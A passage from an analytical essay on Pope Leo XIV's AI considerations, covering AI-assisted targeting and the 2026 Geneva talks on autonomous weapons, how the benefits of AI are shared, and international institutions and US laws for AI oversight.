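| Time for judgement | About 20 seconds for each target, mainly to check that it was a man | It described no such practice |
| Protection of civilians | In the first weeks, commanders allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | It assesses each strike individually and rejects those with excessive harm |
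| Decisions that can be reconstructed | Nobody had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone | Analysts must verify that targets meet the legal definition |
| Human control of lethal force | People approved the targets | People approved the targets |

Both sides agree that the system existed, that it combined intelligence about individuals and that people made the decisions to strike. The military's claim that the system made no predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which one of its colonels described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting. He too said that people made the decisions. The figures for time spent per target and permitted civilian deaths come only from anonymous officers. Several of them gave matching accounts, but no independent investigator has published an examination of the system.

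If the officers are right that each review took 20 seconds, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or roughly one working week for five people. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to a militant group. According to Abraham, these people could include police officers, relatives of militants, and people who happened to share a militant's name or use his old phone. We don't know how many of them the military attacked.

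On the officers' account, Lavender fails Leo's criteria badly. Yet the ban he wants would not cover it, because a person approved each target and other people carried out the strike, so it is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Before the Geneva meeting, Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, raised this wider problem by asking what a new agreement would mean for civilians in "algorithmic warfare". Drones that people still control remotely also put civilians in great danger. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to United Nations (UN) figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The demand in nn. 198–200 for effective human oversight may therefore matter more to people in today's wars than the ban.

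### What "disarmed" means

Leo has used the language of disarmament since the evening of his election in May 2025, when he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square a peace that was "unarmed and disarming". A few days later he asked journalists to disarm their words. In n. 110 of the encyclical he calls for AI to be disarmed, and he again means more than weapons. To disarm AI is to free it from monopoly and from the commercial and geopolitical rivalry that now drives it. In this sense, even a chatbot for schoolchildren is "armed" if a company rushes it out to beat a competitor.

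In the speech he narrows the meaning of "disarm". The sentence about disarming follows directly from the one about life, freedom and force, and leads to the appeal on autonomous weapons. A listener who hadn't read n. 110 would reasonably think he was talking only about war.

Leo had already spoken publicly about AI in war. On 14 May, at Sapienza University in Rome, he said that the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran showed an "inhuman evolution" in the relationship between war and new technologies. He asked for vigilance so that AI would not "remove responsibility from human choices", according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026). Presenting the encyclical eleven days later, he said he had heard of weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV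 tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). He also compared AI to nuclear energy.

The wider meaning helps explain the narrower one, since fear of a rival is a common reason to give a weapon more autonomy. But the wider meaning includes both less rivalry and less monopoly, and these goals can conflict. If a regulator breaks up a monopoly, several companies may compete harder than the monopolist had to. The two goals are compatible only if the competitors also accept common limits, and governments would have to accept common limits on weapons too.

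### Would machines obey the laws of war better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that soldiers commit crimes because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death. When the US Army surveyed troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported having mistreated them. Arkin argued that a robot would not act out of revenge and, because it doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, could hold its fire until a target was confirmed. It could also record what the soldiers beside it do. He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones.

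Robots also save the lives of the soldiers they replace. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position with robots alone, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots had saved lives "more than 22,000 times" by going into the most dangerous places, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026). This is a very good argument for robots but a weaker one for autonomous weapons, because a robot can carry ammunition or a wounded man without attacking anyone, and an operator in a bunker can decide when an armed one fires.

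Arkin's argument is about machines that engineers might build. An ethical governor would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender, which is the difficult part. Even if engineers solve this, attacks might become more common once armies can make them without losing soldiers. In an invented example, troops wrongly kill 5 civilians in every 100 attacks and machines only 2. If the army makes 1,000 attacks with machines instead of 100 with troops, it wrongly kills 20 civilians instead of 5. The machines would save civilians overall only if the army made fewer than 250 attacks with them.

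The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, objects on principle. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is not a problem "you can fix with better technology". *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, adds that the person who authorises such a weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye". But an artillery crew doesn't either, and few people want to ban artillery for that reason. The more useful difference is that gunners aim at a particular place that someone has judged a lawful target, while someone who releases an autonomous weapon may know only the area it will search and the type of target it will look for.

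This view is hardest to defend if a machine would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A mother whose children would survive under the machine has little reason to prefer a human soldier. Anyone who agrees with Hinds has to accept that the ban could then lead to more deaths, much as someone who rejects torture in every case accepts that it might sometimes have produced useful information. Nobody has shown that such machines exist, so the ban does not yet involve this tradeoff, though it could in the future.

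Hinds's other argument is that a commander, unlike a machine, can answer for breaking the law. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon might commit what would otherwise be a war crime without anyone being justly to blame. A commander who releases a weapon he knows to be unreliable is clearly at fault, as he would be if he fired rockets blindly into a town. But if a well-tested weapon attacks a wedding, he may have neither intended nor foreseen it. Although his government could still owe compensation, a criminal court would probably find nobody to convict. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prevent such cases by also banning weapons that their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

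### Jamming, inspection and rivals

Human control has a practical disadvantage in battle. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. If the operator has chosen a particular tank before the link fails, a person has still selected the target, and the drone only completes the last few hundred metres. A treaty could allow this but forbid drones that lose contact and then look for somebody else to attack.

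An inspector would struggle to tell the two drones apart, though, because they may have the same camera, motor and explosive, and a soldier could load the forbidden software in minutes. Countries can count missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for permission to attack. Records of each attack might help afterwards, as Leo's requirement of reconstruction suggests, but only if a government accused of a violation handed them over unaltered.

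Countries have sometimes banned weapons without requiring inspections. In 1995, members of the same convention whose parties met in Geneva this November banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have used them widely since. It probably helped the ban hold that these lasers were not very useful, whereas drones now dominate the fighting in Ukraine.

The 1997 landmine treaty is a less encouraging precedent. Russia never joined it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they needed mines because Russia had them, and they left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. They would presumably reason the same way about autonomous weapons, which would put armies in the same kind of race as AI developers. More than 150 countries remain in the mine treaty, however, so an incomplete ban can still limit how many armies stock a weapon and how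 easily anyone can buy it.

That matters more for cheap weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or make. A treaty does not bind criminal gangs, but it could require governments to control exports and punish sellers. The great powers have a selfish reason to want this, because they have the most to lose from weapons that let a small group threaten a large army.

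### The talks in Geneva

The meeting that Leo had in mind, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, opened on 16 November. The convention restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons and has 128 parties. Global Issues reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the parties to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

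Government experts had already done much of the preparation. In 2023 they received the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). They could write down what an agreement might contain but not decide whether it would be a treaty. Their chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

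The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An ordinary landmine kills without anyone's decision, but it seems to fall outside this description because it doesn't identify or select anybody. The description covers attacks on vehicles and buildings as well as people, so it includes more than the weapons that most concern Leo, and a ban on everything it covers would be harder to agree on.

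In August, the ICRC (2026) proposed a way to divide this category. Its proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings directly and allow others to attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, and a camera can often recognise one. A house becomes a military objective only if soldiers are using it, and a sensor may not be able to detect that.

Every party in Geneva had to agree to any decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks ended at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

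| | What the agreement would do | Legal force | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV's speech | Ban lethal autonomous weapons | A ban, which implies binding rules | Concrete steps in November, no final date |
| ICRC | Ban those that target people and restrict the rest | Binding | Draft within a year |
| United States | Offer guidelines | Not binding | Five years |
| Outcome on 21 November | Still open | Undecided | Two years |

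The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He told Agence France-Presse that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the work to establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate.

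Journalists disagreed about whether this was progress. The New Indian Express reported that countries had opened a path towards an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, emphasised that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that talks would continue until 2028. Both descriptions are accurate. The parties are now tasked with producing an instrument and not just its possible elements, which is a real change from 2023. But the instrument could still be non-binding, and any single country can block a binding one.

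Leo had asked for "concrete steps" towards a ban. Agreeing to draft a text is arguably a concrete step, though it doesn't guarantee a ban. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) described the deal as falling well short of the binding ban many states wanted. If the talks fail, the countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere without the reluctant powers, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. That treaty would have stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

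Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said after the talks that autonomous weapons technology, including AI that helps with targeting, is already in use on the battlefield, according to The New Indian Express. Existing law still covers these weapons. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution confirming that the laws of war apply to them, as Global Issues notes. But rules written specifically for these weapons may be two years away or more, and NPR reports a worry that the technology will advance rapidly in the meantime.

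## The fourth consideration: AI directed to the common good

Leo XIV's first three considerations are mostly about preventing harm, while the fourth is about who benefits when AI works well. He says intelligent technologies must serve the common good and must never become ends in themselves or serve only the interests of a privileged few. He adds that people should share the benefits fairly, above all with those most in need.

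AI becomes an end in itself when people pursue it without asking what it is for. For example, an education ministry might put a chatbot in every school mainly so it can announce it, and never find out whether the children learn more.

Leo XIV quotes n. 161 of the encyclical, which connects justice today with access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical treatment, knowledge, tools and opportunities. The English version of the speech has "requires", but the Italian, *passa anche attraverso* (roughly, "also passes through"), is softer and presents access as only one part of justice. He gives other parts in the sentence citing nn. 71–72, where he wants the development of AI to promote solidarity and participation at different levels of the global community, with priority for the neediest. A company could largely satisfy n. 161 by giving its product away, but to satisfy the sentence based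 on nn. 71–72, it would also have to give recipients some part in decisions about the product.

Catholic social teaching refers to giving priority to the neediest as the preferential option for the poor. This priority can conflict with the aim of producing the largest total benefit. Suppose that one way of developing AI would raise incomes by 10 in rich countries and by 1 in poor ones, while a slower way would raise them by 6 and 2. Someone who looks only at the total would prefer the faster way, which yields 11 rather than 8. Leo would presumably prefer the slower one. But if the faster way made AI so cheap that poor countries soon gained 3, anyone who puts the poor first should choose it too. Part of the disagreement between Leo and defenders of the market is therefore about how much each way of developing AI would actually help the poor, which is a question of fact.

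### Using AI, gaining from it and having a say

"Sharing the benefits" can mean that people can use AI, that they gain income or health from it, or that they have a say in how developers build it. People in a poor region could use an AI diagnostic tool without gaining income or health from it or having a say in how developers build it.

Software can look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the World Health Organization has recommended it for screening people aged 15 and over since 2021. In a hypothetical district, a company gives this software to the only hospital. The hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. Nurses who relied on symptoms used to find 40 of them, and the software finds 90. But the hospital still has enough medicine for only 30 patients, so it treats no more people than before, even though everyone in the district now has access to AI.

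The company keeps the 10,000 scans and uses them to improve a version it sells to hospitals abroad, so the income goes elsewhere. If the software often misses tuberculosis in patients who also have HIV, because its developers trained it mainly on scans of other people, the nurses can complain but can't make anyone fix it.

People can also benefit from AI without using it. A vaccine designed with AI may protect a child in a village where nobody has used a chatbot. Figures on use are therefore an imperfect guide to who benefits, though they are much easier to find than figures on health or income.

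### Who uses AI

The most detailed international figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which sells AI products. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, using anonymous activity data from its own platforms, adjusted for differences in devices, operating systems, internet access and population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 147 economies and found a strong correlation between AI use and national income. The measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with one all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

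The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The latest figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North means roughly the richer countries and the Global South the poorer ones.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
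|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the gap in AI use between North and South is widening. This is true in percentage points, because use is growing at a similar rate in both and the North started from a higher level. The ratio between the two has barely changed, so poorer countries are keeping pace but not catching up. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2% of its earlier level compared with 4.7% in the North.

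The same figures imply that the Global South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and roughly two-thirds of AI users. It would be wrong to call these users a privileged few. Leo is saying what must not happen, but a listener could easily think he is describing the present.

Much of the gap in AI use reflects an older gap in internet access. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's AI figures for early 2026 by these shares implies that about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with about 23% in the South. The ratio between North and South falls from 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is rough, because the internet figures include children and old people, but it suggests that a cheaper model would do little for many of the people who don't use AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025)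 estimated that nearly four billion people still lacked the basics needed to take part in the AI economy.

National figures vary far more. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%, although it is home to most of the leading developers.

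### Where the computing power is

A student in Nairobi can send a question to a computer in Virginia, so the computer's location matters little for everyday use. It matters more for who earns income from AI and who controls it, and computing power is far more concentrated than AI use.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 391 data centres built mainly for AI, with a combined electrical capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts of this, or 67%. Epoch AI, a research group, instead measured the performance of clusters of AI chips and found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of it and China 15%. These shares are uncertain because, according to the website *US vs China*, the dataset covers only about 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Still, both estimates put the American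 share at two-thirds or more.

A data centre on a country's own soil may still be under foreign control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States. By value, American companies operated 48% of all the projects and 56% of those meant specifically for AI. Domestic companies operated 19% of the AI projects by value. Another 25% had no identified operator, so the domestic share may be higher.

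These data centres also have very few suppliers. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Leo discusses concentrated power in n. 108. Such power is a problem even while the products are cheap or free, because whoever controls a service can later raise its price, withdraw it or change what it will do. The invented hospital would be in a weak position to object once it had stopped training nurses to recognise tuberculosis by symptoms. The Rome Call reports that at a conference in May, Archbishop Pegoraro said discussing AI governance means asking "who is guiding these processes" and how they affect the most vulnerable. A handful of American companies control much of the computing power.

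### Who gains

Evidence on income and learning is thinner and comes mostly from single experiments. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no difference to business results on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 20%, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse, so equal access to the adviser widened the gap between them. Both groups used the adviser, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

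An experiment in Nigeria had much better results. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied secondary school students who used a chatbot to practise English after school for six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who had not joined the programme, enough to move an average student past about 12 of every 100 classmates. The chatbot was a commercial product, but somebody had to arrange the computers, the internet connection and a teacher to guide the sessions.

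In n. 173 Leo turns to the hidden workers who help build AI by labelling images, rating answers and reading disturbing material so that a model can learn to avoid it. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. They took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, 12.50 dollars an hour for the work. Sama said this also had to cover its buildings, managers and benefits. Several workers told Perrigo that the material had harmed them mentally.

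Defenders of such work can fairly say that it often pays as well as other local jobs, and that workers lose income when a company pulls out. Some workers lost their jobs when Sama ended its contract with OpenAI early. But Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum novarum* that a worker who accepts bad terms because he fears something worse is a victim of force and injustice. The remedy is better pay and psychological care, which a company could provide without cutting the jobs.

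These workers also show that people can take part in AI development without having a say in it. They shape what a model will and won't write, but they follow someone else's instructions, often without knowing which product they are working on.

### Data and models as shared goods

The universal destination of goods began as a principle about material goods such as land and food. John Paul II extended it in *Centesimus annus* (1991), where he wrote that owning know-how, technology and skill was becoming no less important than owning land. A trained AI model fits this newer kind of property fairly well.

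The case for sharing a model is partly stronger than the case for sharing a field, because a second hospital can use a copy of a model without taking anything from the first, while two families can't eat the same wheat. Chips are more like wheat, since a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. But the case for sharing a model is also weaker in one respect, because the field was there before anyone owned it, while a model exists only because somebody paid for the chips and the engineers. If every company had to give its models away at once, fewer companies would build them. Patent law handles a similar problem by protecting an inventor for a limited time. Leo's principle would allow something like that, since he accepts private property and denies only that the owner's rights come first.

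Leo treats data as a shared good in n. 109, and the hospital example suggests why he might. One X-ray is worth almost nothing to a developer, so a patient has no bargaining power if she threatens to withhold hers, but all 10,000 patients together have some. A district that negotiated for them could offer the scans in return for medicine, a share of later sales and a promise to test the software on people with HIV. If the law treats the scans only as 10,000 separate pieces of private property, nobody can make that offer. But data can be a shared good without being public. Patients who agreed to this bargain would still not want their neighbours to see their scans.

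### The case for leaving it to the market

Many economists would expect AI to spread without much central direction, because companies compete for customers and prices fall, and they have good evidence. No government planned the spread of AI tools, but according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), more than 1.2 billion people used them within three years, faster than people took up the internet or the smartphone.

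Prices have fallen quickly too. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index and Muse Ember a score of 36. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. For a clinic, the eight-point difference may matter a great deal in a hard diagnosis, but probably not in translating a leaflet about malaria.

Some companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. A hospital with suitable computers could run one without sending patients' data abroad, and the developer could not switch it off. Competition can therefore give people some control over AI as well as access to it.

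Companies have also made their models better in languages other than English, presumably because they want more customers. On one common test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was 20 percentage points less accurate when answering in Japanese than in English. With GPT-4o the difference was 9 points. Microsoft thinks such improvements help explain why AI use is growing so fast in Asia, including in fairly poor countries such as Laos and Cambodia.

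In a 2004 study of the United States from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a few companies could make enormous profits while producing much larger gains for everyone else. Rules meant to spread those gains could slow them, especially if only the biggest companies can afford to comply.

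Leo replies in the encyclical that anyone who expects AI to benefit everybody automatically is ignoring the evidence, and in n. 163 he addresses the limits of the market. The best-known limit is that companies respond to what people can pay, which may have little to do with what they need. Nordhaus's consumers could afford the products. A developer can earn much less from a language with two million poor speakers than from Japanese. Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where AI use has grown fastest since June 2025 includes none in Africa.

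The history of HIV treatment supports both sides. Effective drug combinations became standard in rich countries in 1996, at more than 10,000 dollars a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for about 350 dollars. Competition could lower the price only because Indian law at the time did not allow patents on medicines themselves. Most African patients still needed public money to pay even the lower price, and millions of people died before treatment reached them. AI prices are falling much faster than HIV drug prices did, with far less help from governments, but the tuberculosis patients in the example would still be waiting for medicine.

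The data on AI use support the market's case more than Leo's reply suggests. Use is growing almost everywhere, and the South is keeping pace, though providing the missing electricity and internet connections will probably require public investment. The Kenyan and Nigerian results on income and health suggest that access alone is not enough, which supports Leo, but two experiments can't show how the gains will be divided across the world. The market's case is weakest on whether people have a say in how AI is developed. A hospital can download an open-weight model and adapt it to Yoruba, but a company in another country decides what the next model learns and whether to release it.

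## The fifth consideration: institutions that can apply known principles

In his last consideration, Leo XIV says that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He calls this "perhaps" the most urgent challenge. For example, a hospital that disagrees with a foreign developer about its next model has no international body to complain to.

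Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a company should not release a model that would help a terrorist make a deadly virus. But somebody has to choose the tests, check the results and stop the release if the model fails, and in most countries the company does all of this itself. Somebody also has to enforce the first four considerations. Two developers racing each other need a penalty or a way to check on each other, an injured factory owner needs a court, and a traveller on a watch list needs an official with the power to remove her name.

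At the United Nations General Assembly in 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Leo XIV warns in n. 106 of the encyclical that technology often grows faster than the norms and institutions that could govern it.

Pope Leo is asking for international institutions at a time when, as he writes in n. 201, the existing ones seem weaker than before, partly because of how they work and partly because governments lack the shared will to support or reform them. He thinks markets spread across borders after 1989 without a political framework to match. In n. 226 he calls the UN essential but says it needs profound reform, not only technical adjustments.

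Earlier popes asked for more. John XXIII wrote in *Pacem in terris* (1963) that some problems need a public authority with worldwide reach, and Benedict XVI called in *Caritas in veritate* (2009) for a "true world political authority". In n. 64 Leo only invites people to consider ways to cooperate and more effective international institutions, which must respect the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations.

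The Catholic writer George Weigel complained in 2009 that Benedict had given little idea of how his world authority would operate. The same complaint applies to Leo, who doesn't say who would run his institutions, who would pay for them, or what would happen to a country that ignored them. At least one of his listeners had already proposed something more definite. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke at the October meeting, suggested with the researcher Anka Reuel in 2023 that governments and companies set up a neutral international agency for AI. His *Report from the Vatican* (2026) endorses all five considerations.

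### What the four parts would require

Leo says the institutions should provide shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm. In the English text that Marcus reproduces, Leo cites nn. 105 and 107 here. He does not describe the institutions themselves.

Shared standards need more detail than a list of values. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts. One laboratory asks each question once and reports a failure rate of 2%. Another asks each question 100 times and counts a failure if any answer is dangerous. If the attempts are independent, it will report about 87%. Both laboratories are honest, but a minister comparing their reports would think they had tested different models. A useful standard would specify how many attempts testers make, what tools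 they may use and what result should stop a release. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying in July that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

Independent overseers need access that a company can't withdraw. For instance, METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but the company decided how much of it the public could read. Overseers also need funding that doesn't come from the company they are checking. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured air pollution from factories. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles. Independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid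 them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more accurately, and the factories they visited polluted less.

In n. 105 Leo describes accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and, when necessary, correct it. In practice, a named executive might sign a model's safety report, keep the evidence behind it and face a penalty for hiding an accident. Leo wants accountability at every stage, from design to use, so a hospital that relies on a faulty program would also have to answer for its part.

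Remedies are the hardest part to provide across borders. If American software harms a patient in Kenya, she can sue in the United States, which is expensive, or sue at home and, if she wins, ask an American court to make the company pay. Money may also be the wrong remedy. If an agency's program wrongly labels someone a fraud, that person needs the agency to correct its records and send the correction to everyone who received them.

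### Who chooses the values

Leo's reference to n. 107 adds a political question to these practical ones. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system act according to human values or intentions. Typically, a company's staff write down how a model should behave and train it towards answers that fit that description. Leo objects that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values, because their moral vision then becomes the system's "invisible infrastructure".

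For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether her dying father should consider assisted suicide. The chatbot could set out the arguments, advise against it, or only tell her to speak to a doctor. The company that trains the chatbot chooses which response families get in both Poland and the Netherlands, and most of them will not know that the company made this choice.

In n. 198 Leo supports the aim of alignment, calling it important to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible. But he also wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of social justice, and he wants a politics "capable of slowing things down". Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai in July, when he said that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026).

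Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2023. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half the ideas on the public's list were also on the company's own. A model trained on the public's list performed about as well as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias. However, the participants were all American, and the company's researchers still decided how to turn the votes into training.

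Political involvement can also replace one narrow group with another. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and few Chinese citizens had any say in that. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, told Catholic legislators in August that oversight should ensure that "no single ideology or interest" dictates an AI system's values. That would rule out a government's ideology as well as a company's, but it leaves open what legislators should do when citizens disagree.

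### What exists in December 2026

The UN now has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and Guterres is asking for more. Six countries and ten companies have signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have put forward three major federal proposals.

| | Shared standards | Independent oversight | Accountability | Remedies for harm |
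|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Shared evidence but no rules | Experts who advise and cannot inspect | No power over companies | None |
| Guterres's proposal | Common baselines and tests | Yes, in a form still to be agreed | Intended to reach companies | Not specified |
| Paris Call | No common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None reported |
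| Three state laws | Similar duties, but companies write their own safety frameworks | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Incident reports and fines | Mainly penalties paid to the state |
| Three proposals in Congress | Federal evaluations | A new regulator | Power to block dangerous models | Liability to third parties in one draft |

The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and later appointed 40 experts to it, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. Their job is to give every government the same evidence. In June they warned that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, UNRIC reports. This pace is also a problem for the panel, because it reports annually. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, it will increase about tenfold between reports.

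Guterres described AI at the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July, as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). GDN Online reported, however, that the governments had come to discuss rules, not to write a treaty.

Guterres went further on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in a report republished as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described this more cautiously as a call to "begin discussions". The Express Tribune's *UN chief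 calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres suggested countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

This closely matches the first two parts of Leo's demand. The next day Guterres came closer to the third when he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act.

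The Paris Call of 9 November has the advantage of including companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, along with countries such as France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could be very useful if other companies learn from one company's accident. But they set no deadlines, and the words "where appropriate" allow a company to decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model.

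The state laws have legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. In terms of the racing game, a developer that expects to gain more than the fine by hiding an incident has little financial reason to report it.

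Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits come closest to the independent oversight Leo describes. The Gujarat experiment suggests that their value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

These laws mainly cover disasters. California, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause over $1 billion in damage. A mother with a false welfare debt or a traveller on the wrong list would have to rely on other laws.

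Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

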